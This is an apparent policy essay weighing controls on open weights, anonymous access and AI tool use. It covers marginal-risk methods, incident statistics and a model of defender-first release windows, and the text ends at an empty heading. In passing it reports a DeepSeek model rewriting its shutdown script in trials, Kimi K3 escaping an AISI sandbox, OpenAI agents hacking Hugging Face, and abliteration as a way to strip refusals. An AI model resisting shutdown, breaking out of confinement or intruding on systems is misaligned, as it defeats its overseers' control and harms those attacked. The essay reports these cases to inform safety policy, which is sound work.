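# Evidence of Harm and the Case for Controls on Open Weights, Anonymous Access and Tool Use in AI

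## The three features and the rules aimed at them

The developer of an AI model decides how other people can use it. The developer can publish the model as a file for download, or keep the file and answer requests from its own servers. It can ask users who they are or let them stay anonymous. It can limit the model to writing text, or connect it to a browser, a command line or an email account. Governments and AI companies have proposed or adopted restrictions on published weights, anonymous access and tool use because they believe each of these features makes serious misuse easier. Critics respond that ordinary users depend on them too.

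### Weights and hosts

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the program turns inputs into useful outputs. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). But the finished weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without repeating the training.

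An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Users reach a closed model only through a service that its developer or a licensed host runs. "Open source" is a looser label. Most developers who publish weights withhold their training data and code, so outsiders can use and alter the model but cannot rebuild it. Some developers of closed models offer only a chat application. Others offer an API, an interface through which outside programs send requests, and some let customers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples.

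Hosted access is the use of a model on someone else's servers. Every request and answer passes through those servers, so the host can log them, refuse a request, ban an account, update the model or withdraw it. Someone who has published a model's weights can't do any of this for copies that other people run.

Logging can help a developer identify and ban people who misuse its model. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic found people using its closed model, Claude, in ways that could support biological weapons development. The company banned and reported the accounts and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards against misuse. It was able to do this partly because the conversations ran on a system it oversees. When a model runs on a user's own hardware, its developer receives no record of what the user asked.

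Refusal is more complicated because it happens in two places. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and that training is stored in the weights. Hosts add separate programs that filter requests and answers, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without these filters. Users can remove the trained refusals by fine-tuning the model or by editing its weights directly, which is called abliteration. CBS News found more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Attackers also use prompts to get harmful answers from closed models at a high rate, and customers have used fine-tuning services to override the safeguards of hosted models.

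*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases to show how open weights limit a developer's ability to update or withdraw a model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. If gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected file but could not have made anyone use it.

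Some obstacles to misuse remain after a model is published. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take it down, which stops many casual users, though not those who already have a copy or know where to find one. Size is another obstacle. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to serve and fine-tune. They therefore expect the added danger at the frontier to come mostly from well-resourced actors. They also give the counterargument that one skilled team can strip the safeguards and publish the result for people without that skill to download.

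### Anonymous access and tool use

Anonymous access means that the provider does not know who the user is. In the everyday case, someone opens a free chatbot account with a spare email address and asks about a rash. The host can see, log or refuse the question, but has no name to attach to it. People can also get anonymous access through a reseller, a server that its owner has left open to the internet, or a private copy of an open-weight model. These routes differ in what remains visible. A host can ban an account under a false name, though the same person can open another the next day, while a private copy involves no account to ban.

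Tool use is a model's ability to act through other software. For example, when someone asks an assistant to move a dental appointment, the model writes a short instruction in a fixed format, a surrounding program carries it out in the calendar, and the result goes back to the model as new input. An agent is a model that runs in this kind of loop, taking many steps without a person directing each one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) identifies this ability to act and directly affect connected systems as the main difference between agents and earlier generative models.

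The program surrounding a model determines which tools the model can use. A chat service decides whether its model may browse the web. A customer who reaches the same model through an API can write a program that gives it a command line. The host sees the model's instructions but does not control the machine that executes them. A user who downloads the weights controls both the model and the machine.

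The three features often appear together in discussions of misuse, but any of them can occur without the others.

| Case | Weights | Does the provider know the user? | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee signs in to DeepSeek's own website to summarise a document | Open | It has an account and a log | No |
| A hobbyist runs a downloaded model at home and lets it use the command line | Open | No | Yes |
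| A thief runs a coding agent with a stolen password | Closed | No, the log shows the victim | Yes |
| A vetted security firm asks a restricted model to explain a piece of malware | Closed | Yes | No |

A ban on publishing weights would not stop someone from stealing them, and identity checks at the big AI companies would not affect hobbyists who run models themselves. Microsoft and NVIDIA make a related point in joint guidance for businesses, which Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* summarises: "Weight openness alone does not determine an AI system's risk." They say the risk also depends on how the model is used and the safeguards around it, and that the practical difference between open and closed models is who has to supply those safeguards. A closed model's weights could also be stolen, though no confirmed public case was known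 as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report*.

### What the features are good for

Open weights can lower costs and give organisations more control. Organisations can run a model on their own premises without sending data to its developer, adapt it to a language or profession that large companies neglect, and rely on it not to change unless they change it. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a long simulated network attack cost about $46 to run with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model that got about as far. Some safety research also requires access to the weights, and defenders sometimes need a model that will not refuse them. CBS News reports that after OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face used open-weight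 models for part of its investigation because Claude's safeguards had mistaken its analysis for an attack. Tse and colleagues argue that open weights also have a political benefit, because they spread the capacity to build and govern AI beyond a few firms and countries.

Whether these benefits justify a release depends on the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the benefits may outweigh the added risk for models "not capable enough to be dangerous". Tse and colleagues cite this passage but leave out that condition.

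Anonymity protects people who ask about an illness, a debt or an abusive partner and do not want a company to store the question with their name. It also keeps services open to people without the required identity documents. Removing an agent's tools makes it safer largely by making it less useful, because a model without tools can suggest a correction to a program but cannot make it, run the program and correct it again.

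### Forms of control

Most controls on weights apply before publication, because few work afterwards. The most detailed recent example is a policy that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published on 3 December 2026. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company will approve hosted service and weight release separately, so a model may be approved for one and not the other. It will compare each new model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. A model weaker than the best open model is released under standard procedures. One that matches or beats the best open model, but not the leading closed models, requires risk mitigation, a test without server-side filters and the consent of an ethics committee. If a model reaches the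 level of the leading closed models in any area, DeepSeek will publish the weights only after an analysis documents a safety margin below critical thresholds.

The lowest tier is based on marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people can already do with the alternatives. If a better model is already free to download, a weaker one should add little. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that small additions can accumulate over successive releases, and DeepSeek's baseline rises each time anyone publishes a stronger model. The policy also relies on expert judgement, not fixed numerical limits. The test without filters does address a real difference between the hosted and downloaded products. Concordia AI had found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of trials without the provider's filters and in 12% with them.

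Developers have other options short of full release. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners for testing, then more widely and through an API, and finally by publishing the weights. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba launched the newest edition of its flagship Qwen series without publishing the weights. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it.

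Keeping dangerous material out of the training data is one of the few safeguards that still work after a model is downloaded. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes joint research in which such filtering was over ten times more effective against malicious fine-tuning than defences added after training. Filtering is weaker when open weights are combined with tool use, because a model with a search tool can look up what its training left out.

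Governments can also require a licence or forbid a release. China's commerce ministry has drafted an export ban on AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, with possible limits on deploying "world-leading" models abroad. Limits on hosting apply to the companies that store or run a model. For example, a sharing site's terms of service can exclude versions modified for harm.

Controls on anonymous access begin with identity checks. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that, for some uses of Claude, the company may ask for a physical government photo ID and a live selfie, which an outside firm collects and holds. A stricter control reserves certain abilities for vetted users. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives approved security workers a model that refuses fewer of their requests. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026)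 describes this as a shift from restricting what models do to verifying who uses them. Anthropic went further with Mythos Preview, a model strong at hacking, by offering it only to selected organisations for defensive work.

The basic rule for tools is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues place it first among ten principles for managing agents. An assistant that sorts email may need to read messages but not to send or delete them. Sandboxing, a stronger measure, confines an agent to a closed environment without access to the internet or to outside files. Sandboxes can fail, as when Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 got out of a testing environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, although Ding and Anderson note that it did not go on to attack other companies' websites. Sandboxing also can't fully confine an agent whose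 job is to act in the outside world.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

Open-weight models were clearly weaker than closed ones until 2026, so the dispute about publishing them was mostly about the future. On 17 July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3. By Moonshot's own account, the model trailed the best from Anthropic and OpenAI, yet it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that demand was so high that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions within three days, but still planned to release the weights by 27 July so that others could host and modify the model.

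By the end of that month, the launch had set off an argument in the United States over banning Chinese open models (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*). More than 70 companies signed a letter against prohibiting open weights, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed part of their case. In China, President Xi Jinping endorsed openness in July but called for security and controllability in the same speech (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*).

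Closed models were meanwhile becoming more dangerous. In April, AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in two closed models. It estimated that recent open-weight models trailed the closed frontier in hacking by only four to seven months, so restrictions on a closed model may delay unrestricted access to a comparable one by a few months. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that OpenAI released the model for defensive security tasks only and blocked exploit creation. A developer could not enforce such a block on a model that people had already downloaded.

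Whether any of this justifies a rule depends on three separate claims. Ding and Anderson mention a case that helps to distinguish them. The security firm CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries.

The claim that a feature was present is the easiest to establish, but even that requires more than the name of the model. DeepSeek offers its models both as a hosted service and as downloadable weights. If the hackers used the hosted service, the company could have logged and banned them, and the attacks would provide little evidence about published weights.

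The feature caused the harm if there would have been less harm without it. If the hackers did run a private copy, then without it they might have given up or hit fewer targets. They might equally have switched to another open-weight model, a stolen account on a closed one, or the tools they had used before. This is called substitution, and the easier it is, the less of the harm can be attributed to the feature.

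Even where a feature caused a harm, a rule aimed at that feature might not have prevented it. A rule on new releases does not affect model files people have already downloaded, and one country's rule may not bind a developer in another. A rule can also prevent harm that the feature did not cause. For example, an identity check might catch a careless criminal who would have done the same thing under his own name.

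## What would show that a feature causes harm

Whether open weights caused an attack depends on what would have happened if the attackers had not had them. Nobody can observe that, so researchers have to estimate it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a procedure for estimating the marginal risk of open-weight models relative to closed models, web search and whatever else people already have. The first *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) described a high-level consensus that openness should be judged by marginal risk. The report defines marginal risk so that a release can lower a risk as well as raise it.

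### Six steps

The procedure borrows from threat modelling in computer security. Spear phishing, the sending of scam emails tailored to one victim, makes a convenient example.

1. Name the threat: what the misuse is, how someone would carry it out, and who would do it with what resources. Here, a scammer with little skill has a language model write emails that mention the victim's job or friends.
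2. Estimate the existing risk without open-weight models. Scammers already write such emails by hand, so the question is how many people they deceive and how much those people lose.
3. List the existing defences, such as spam filters and the protections in operating systems, and find out how well they work.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. A convincing email from an open-weight model is not enough. Such emails have to do more damage, given those defences, than scammers could do by hand or with a closed model.
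5. Ask how easily defenders could respond, for instance with better filters, some of which may use AI themselves.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. One assumption might be that writing the email was ever the expensive part of the scam.

Kapoor and colleagues then scored seven earlier studies against these steps, one for each kind of misuse that people had linked to open models.

| Misuse studied | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Added risk | Ease of defence | Assumptions |
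|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spear phishing | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| Malware | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Disinformation | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Biological weapons | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Voice-cloning scams | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Sexual images of people without their consent | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |
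| Child sexual abuse images | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Four of the seven studies offered no evidence of added risk. The disinformation study showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but it left out the cost of spreading it through fake accounts, which is probably larger. The biological weapons study did not compare the models' answers with what anyone can find online. The one complete study, on computer-generated images of child abuse, first measured how rare photorealistic images of this kind were on the forums where abusers trade material. It then traced most computer-generated material to Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight image models, and explained why watermarks and monitoring fail when users control the software.

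These scores measure what a study covered, and Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study may still be right. A row of "No" also does not show that a model is safe. The reviewers chose the seven studies and did not require that each set out to compare open models with closed ones. Several reviewers worked for organisations that publish or promote open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla. These affiliations matter more for the scoring, which involves judgement, than for the steps.

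They also worked through two cases of their own. In one, automated searches for software flaws, they judged the added risk low. Hackers already had free tools for this, defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws first, and the reviewers knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded with an open model. But they made that judgement in February 2024, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that stronger models would not upset the balance between attack and defence. The AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models now trail the best closed models in hacking by only a few months, so both assumptions need checking again.

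The reviewers reached a different conclusion about sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made such images possible, and a Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 with older software. Open image models still added considerable risk, because users could fine-tune them on a particular person, share the result with people who had no technical skill, and switch off any guardrail. The reviewers found that openness does cause harm here, but that a rule on weights already in circulation would do little to reduce it. They did not recommend trying to stop the spread of the underlying models, many of which run on a phone or a laptop. They favoured action against versions tailored for abuse and against the sharing of the images.

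The same steps can be used for anonymous access and tool use with different comparisons. The alternative to anonymous access is the same model with users the host can identify, and the alternative to tool use is the same model with fewer permissions. These steps can't settle whether to restrict a feature, because they don't compare the added risk with the benefits and they cover only dangers that somebody has thought of.

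### The comparison as a formula

The fourth step compares two amounts of harm:

Harm caused by the feature = harm with the feature − harm without it

The second amount is the harm that would remain if the feature were unavailable and attackers switched to other means. Counting every incident that involved the feature as harm it caused treats this amount as zero, as if every attacker would have given up without the feature.

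Suppose, as an invented example, that investigators record 200 incidents in a year that involved an open-weight model, and that 150 of them would have happened anyway with other tools. Openness then caused the other 50. A rule that blocked 40 percent of access to open-weight models would prevent 40 percent of those 50, which is 20 of the 200 incidents recorded.

The last step assumes that the incidents affected by the rule are typical of all 200. Blocking 40 percent of access takes the model away in 80 of them. If those 80 are typical, 60 go ahead by other means and 20 do not. But the rule could prevent almost none if it mostly stops people who have easy alternatives, or all 50 if it stops everyone who depended on the open model.

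The figure of 150 is the hardest to find in practice. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examines a related question, whether an AI company can weaken its safeguards without adding to misuse when a rival already offers an equally capable model with weaker ones. For that to be true, bad actors must know about the rival model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. Their reasoning also applies to a ban on a feature. A given attacker might not have found an existing alternative or managed to use it, so critics who point to alternatives may overstate substitution. In the example, they might say 190 when the true figure is 150.

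Counting incidents is also a poor way to measure harm, because an attacker who has to use a slower tool may still attack but reach fewer victims. A rule may only delay an attack until a comparable model appears, and in a one-year count that delay would look like prevention. The formula should also include the harm that a feature prevents. Hugging Face relied partly on open-weight models to investigate the intrusion by OpenAI's agents, so the response might have been slower without those models. The result should be an absolute amount rather than a percentage because, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out, a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

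"Without the feature" can mean without one open-weight release or without open-weight models as a class. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the worker would have developed the cancer without that mine, even though the mines together caused it. Similarly, if either of two open-weight models would have been enough for an attack, removing only one would not prevent it, but removing both might. The estimated harm from a single release can therefore be zero even when open weights as a class cause a good deal of harm. A company deciding on one release needs a different estimate from a government deciding on a rule for all of them.

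### What incident counts leave out

The share of AI-assisted attacks that involve open-weight models means little without those models' share of all AI use. Suppose they were involved in 30 percent of known attacks. If they also account for 30 percent of use, they appear in attacks in proportion to their popularity. If they account for 10 percent of use, their rate of known attacks per use is almost four times that of closed models. If they account for 60 percent, their rate is less than a third of that of closed models.

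For open-weight models, that denominator is mostly missing. Casper and colleagues explain that use is so scattered that researchers struggle to track where the models spread and what effects they have. This also makes it harder to weigh drawbacks against benefits. Downloads are a weak substitute, since a single download may serve a whole company or never be run. Even a reliable rate of harm would not show whether open weights cause it. People who plan a crime may choose open-weight models because no host is watching, and might use something else if those models were unavailable.

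The known attacks are also a biased sample. A company that hosts a model can find misuse among its own users, as Anthropic did with the accounts it banned over biological weapons. As Tse and colleagues point out, developers have no such record of how private copies are used. Company reports will therefore tend to overstate the role of closed models. Searching Hugging Face for models altered for crime has the opposite bias, because it will find only open-weight ones. Some cases cannot be classified. Kapoor and colleagues, for example, found dark-web advertisements for AI hacking tools but could not tell whether the tools used an open model. With anonymous access, investigators are more likely to identify careless users than careful ones, so the users they know about may be the easiest to stop.

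The features also tend to occur together. Someone who downloads a model, strips its refusals and connects it to a command line has open weights, no host and a powerful tool. If that person breaks into a company, the incident alone can't show which of these mattered. Researchers can learn more from comparisons in which only one thing changes. Concordia AI's test of a DeepSeek model with and without the provider's filters isolates the effect of the filters. An older closed model and a newer open one differ in ability as well as availability, so comparing them would attribute some of the effect of ability to openness.

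Some attacks need two features at once. Suppose ten break-ins each required both a private copy of a model and a command line. By the formula above, each feature caused all ten, so adding the two totals would count every break-in twice. A rule restricting either feature could have prevented the break-ins, so the sensible choice is the rule that burdens ordinary users less.

### Harms too rare to count

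The harms that worry governments most, such as a deliberately started pandemic, have few or no precedents. A short period without cases is weak evidence of safety. If a type of event occurs at random and none has occurred in three years, the data are still compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with an average of about one a year. Such a record therefore provides almost no reassurance about an event that could kill millions.

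Researchers can instead build an estimate from parts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks a harmful scenario into components and first estimates each one for a world without language models, using historical frequencies, past cases and specialists' judgement. The marginal risk is the difference that the models make. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this method to specific attacks, such as one in which criminals break into a small company through a public-facing program, steal its data and then lock its files for ransom. It combines the estimates in a Bayesian network, which links the probability of each event to the events it depends on.

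This makes disagreements easier to locate, because a critic can dispute one probability without disputing the rest, but the estimates still involve guesswork. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report by an industry body of large AI developers, acknowledges that numerical estimates in this field often come from expert consultation rather than historical data. The cybersecurity models also compare a world in which every attacker makes full use of AI with one in which none benefits from it, so they estimate the effect of AI as a whole. Isolating the effect of open weights would require a baseline that already includes closed models, and the difference would probably be smaller. The method does not apply in the same way to scenarios in which an AI system escapes human control, because they have no earlier baseline.

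### When each release is compared with the last

Marginal risk depends on the baseline, the situation with which an analyst compares a release. Companies often use the models already available as the baseline. Bengio and colleagues warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that small additions to risk can accumulate. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a developer may publish any model that adds no more than 5 percent to the risk from models already out. Fifteen releases that each add the full 5 percent would more than double the risk without breaking the rule. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge each open-weight release against the one before.

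The 2026 blog post *marginal risk is bs* makes the harshest version of this objection. It argues that a developer can pass any such test by taking smaller steps more often, and that ten companies that each add 1 percent risk a month together add 10 percent. It also makes the moral argument that a laboratory with a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic is not excused just because another laboratory is equally careless.

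A reader's reply to the post shows that the risk added by one more developer can be a poor guide to the total risk. In the example, three developers each have an 80 percent chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and there is a 10 percent chance that whoever gets there first has made it safe. The chance of disaster is about 89 percent, compared with about 86 percent if there were only two developers. The third developer adds less than 3 percentage points, and could call its marginal risk small. The numbers are made up, but the asbestos mines example has the same structure, and the post's author accepted the reply as a correction to his simpler calculation.

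Company policies already have this problem. According to Williams and colleagues, at least six of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred in some way to competitors' models as a baseline. They doubt that an airline could persuade its regulator to relax safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. Meta's framework had the strictest causation test, under which a model reached the "critical" level only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. Read literally, this test would keep two equally dangerous models below the critical level, because either one could cause the catastrophe without the other. OpenAI would lower its safeguards to reflect a rival's only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it would say so publicly and stay more protective than the rival. Without such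 conditions, every company can lower its safeguards to the level of the least careful one.

One possible solution is a fixed baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. It reports that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use, and recommends that they state their choice. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found the same inconsistency, which makes it hard to compare companies' assurances or notice a rise in risk across the industry.

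A fixed baseline also has drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum notes that it could hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and regards the choice of baseline as unsettled. With open weights, once a dangerous model has been widely downloaded, refusing to publish a similar one prevents little, however high the total risk has climbed. The moving baseline gives a better estimate of what blocking one release would achieve, but only the fixed one shows how far the risk has risen since the start. A fixed baseline also needs a ceiling, a total risk that developers and governments agree not to exceed. DeepSeek's new policy has something like a ceiling, but it applies only to models that reach the level of the leading closed ones. The best open-weight models can keep improving behind that level without the ceiling ever applying to them.

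### What each kind of evidence can establish

No single kind of evidence is enough to estimate every number in the formula, and the same method can be informative about one feature and nearly useless for another.

| Evidence | Open weights | Anonymous access | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Can identify who would lack a substitute if a developer withheld a model. Cannot say how many such people there are. | Can predict whom an identity check would deter. Cannot say how many would turn to stolen accounts. | Can work out which permissions an attack needs. Cannot say how often attackers would manage without them. |
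| Trials with people | Can measure uplift over web search. Cannot isolate openness unless another group gets a comparable closed model. | Can test whether people ask for different things once they have given their names. Cannot show how determined criminals would react. | Can compare people who have a chat model with people who have an agent. Cannot reproduce the risks and rewards of a real crime. |
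| Model tests | Can show what a model will do after someone strips its safeguards. Cannot show that anyone does this or causes harm with it. | Can check whether a host notices a harmful task split across several accounts. Cannot show who is behind real accounts. | Can isolate a tool by running the same model with and without it. Cannot show that attackers lack other software for the job. |
| Records of misuse | Can establish that attackers used an open-weight model, and sometimes where it ran. Cannot give a rate or show what they would have done otherwise. | Can show that attackers used false or stolen accounts. Cannot count those whom nobody caught. | Can show, where logs survive, which actions an agent took. Cannot show whether a person would have done the same by hand. |
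| Before-and-after comparisons | Can estimate how harm changed after a release. Cannot easily separate it from other releases at about the same time. | Can show whether misuse fell after a host introduced checks. Cannot rule out that it moved to another host unless someone measures there too. | Can show whether incidents fell after a host restricted a tool. Cannot credit the restriction if other safeguards changed as well. |

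## Theory: who is delayed when weights are withheld

Withholding a model's weights delays only people who have no other way to get a comparable model. A spy agency might steal the weights, train a copy on a closed model's answers, or use a foreign release. A volunteer who maintains open-source software probably has to wait for something free and legal. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model of these unequal delays. Its inputs are illustrative, so it can show which facts matter to a release decision, but not how much harm open weights cause.

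### The groups and the policies

Commey distinguishes three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute when a developer withholds a model. Opportunistic attackers mostly can't, and their number grows as access gets easier. Defenders are the many separate organisations and maintainers who protect software.

The developer of a finished model that is useful for both attack and defence chooses one of four policies. Under controlled access, it hosts the model or admits only approved users. Under a defender-first window, selected defenders get the model early and everyone else gets the weights later. The other two policies publish the weights immediately, either with default safeguards or with almost none.

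While the developer withholds the model, each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant yearly rate, λ. So a group that still has none is as likely to find one next month as it was in the first month. The average wait is 1/λ years. If a group has several routes to a substitute, such as theft and foreign releases, λ is the sum of their rates. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so their average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years.

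### Two results about delay

The first result concerns the total time each group spends with access. Commey discounts later years at a rate ρ (rho), so early access counts for more. If a group finds a substitute at time T, its discounted access from then on is e^(−ρT)/ρ. Averaging over all possible values of T gives:

Access time under restriction = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

This amount rises with λ. Restriction therefore gives attackers more access time than defenders if and only if attackers find substitutes faster. At the baseline discount rate of 0.35, attackers get 2.09 discounted years and defenders get 1.90. Immediate release would give both groups 2.86. Restriction delays attackers, reducing their access by 0.77 discounted years, but it reduces defenders' access by 0.95.

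The second result concerns a particular date. By time t, a group has found a substitute with probability 1 − e^(−λt). Release raises that probability to 1. If the model is worth q units of capability to the group, release adds:

q × [1 − (1 − e^(−λt))] = q·e^(−λt)

After one year, the baseline rates give these figures:

| Group | Rate a year | Already has a substitute | Capability that release adds |
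|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 61% | 0.39q |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 0.50q |
| Opportunistic attackers | Close to 0 | Almost none | Nearly q |

The comparison between the first two rows assumes that the model is equally useful to both groups. In Commey's baseline, it is slightly more useful to attackers (1.10 against 0.95). With these values, release still adds more to defenders after one year, but it adds more to attackers for roughly the first seven months. The order also reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than attackers.

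### Why this does not settle the ranking

Capability causes or prevents harm only when someone uses it, and opportunistic attackers gain the most from release. Commey therefore scores each policy by its discounted benefits minus its harms, and subtracts a one-time loss because nobody can recall copied weights. A large attacker lead over defenders does disproportionately more harm than a small one. The score also depends on how much software defenders cover, because thousands of maintainers look after programs that a few selected companies would never examine.

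| Policy | Baseline score | Share of 2,048 input combinations in which it scores best | Where it tends to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window | −1.07 | 31.3% | Fairly high opportunistic misuse |
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.11 | 43.6% | Moderate misuse, especially with fast substitution |
| Controlled access | −1.46 | 18.3% | Severe misuse and slow substitution |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.96 | 6.8% | Very low misuse |

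Each policy wins under some combinations of inputs, but the shares depend on the ranges that Commey chose for 13 inputs and are not probabilities. Controlled access wins 32.3 percent of the combinations with wider ranges and only 7.7 percent with narrower ones. The winning baseline window lasts 1.72 years, close to the two-year maximum that Commey allowed, and he warns against reading it as a recommendation.

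The amount of opportunistic misuse affects the ranking more than the speed of substitution by sophisticated attackers does. Controlled access wins 2.5 percent of the quarter of combinations with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2 percent of the quarter with the most. It wins 25.3 percent of the quarter with the slowest substitution and 12.9 percent of the quarter with the fastest.

The good score of safeguarded open weights depends on the assumption that removable safeguards deter 62 percent of opportunistic misuse. Commey accepts that sophisticated attackers will strip them. But opportunists can download versions that others have already stripped, such as those on Hugging Face. If the safeguards deterred nobody and the other inputs stayed the same, this score would fall to about −2.21. The defender-first window's score would also drop, because it ends in the same kind of release. Controlled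 access would then rank first.

### A head start for defenders

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) contains an earlier proposal for "differential access", which means shaping access to models with advanced hacking abilities so that defenders have the advantage. A defender-first window is one way to do this. It creates an exclusive head start only if defenders put protections in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protections at a rate μ (mu), attackers find substitutes at a rate λ, and the window lasts τ (tau) years, the chance of success is:

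μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The first part is the chance that defenders finish before attackers when there is no deadline. The second is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes. At Commey's baseline deployment rate of 2.5 a year, defenders finish first within a one-year window about 70 percent of the time. With slow defenders (0.5 a year) and fast attackers (4 a year), that falls to 11 percent, and removing the deadline would not noticeably raise it.

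Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview, called Project Glasswing, opened a real window of this kind on 7 April 2026. Nine weeks later, on 9 June, the company released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). The case only partly matches Commey's policy because the public got a hosted model with safeguards, not the weights. At Commey's baseline rates, a nine-week window would succeed about a third of the time.

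Defenders found flaws much faster than they fixed them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, and 75 of those had patches. Anthropic said it was still early in the usual 90-day period for fixes, but some maintainers had already asked it to report more slowly. By November, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes. The ledger probably misses some fixes, because VulnCheck traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic.

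Organisations that control their own code moved faster. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. A single deployment rate does not show this difference between companies with security teams and volunteers with a backlog of reports.

Commey's formula also leaves out leaks. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) describes a handful of people in a private online forum who got access with no delay, on the day Anthropic announced the restricted release.

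*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case for such windows. In its game, a defender must find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while an attacker only has to find the flaw and exploit it. When both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34 and defenders are hardly better off. When only defenders get Mythos Preview and attackers keep the previous model, the frequency is 0.26. The best window lasts about 168 days.

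That length depends on an assumed cost of delay and on success rates that GPT-5.1 estimated while playing five expert personas. Attackers in this game also cannot get the new model until the developer releases it. At Commey's baseline rate, a sophisticated attacker would have a 35 percent chance of finding a substitute within those 168 days.

### How well the assumptions hold

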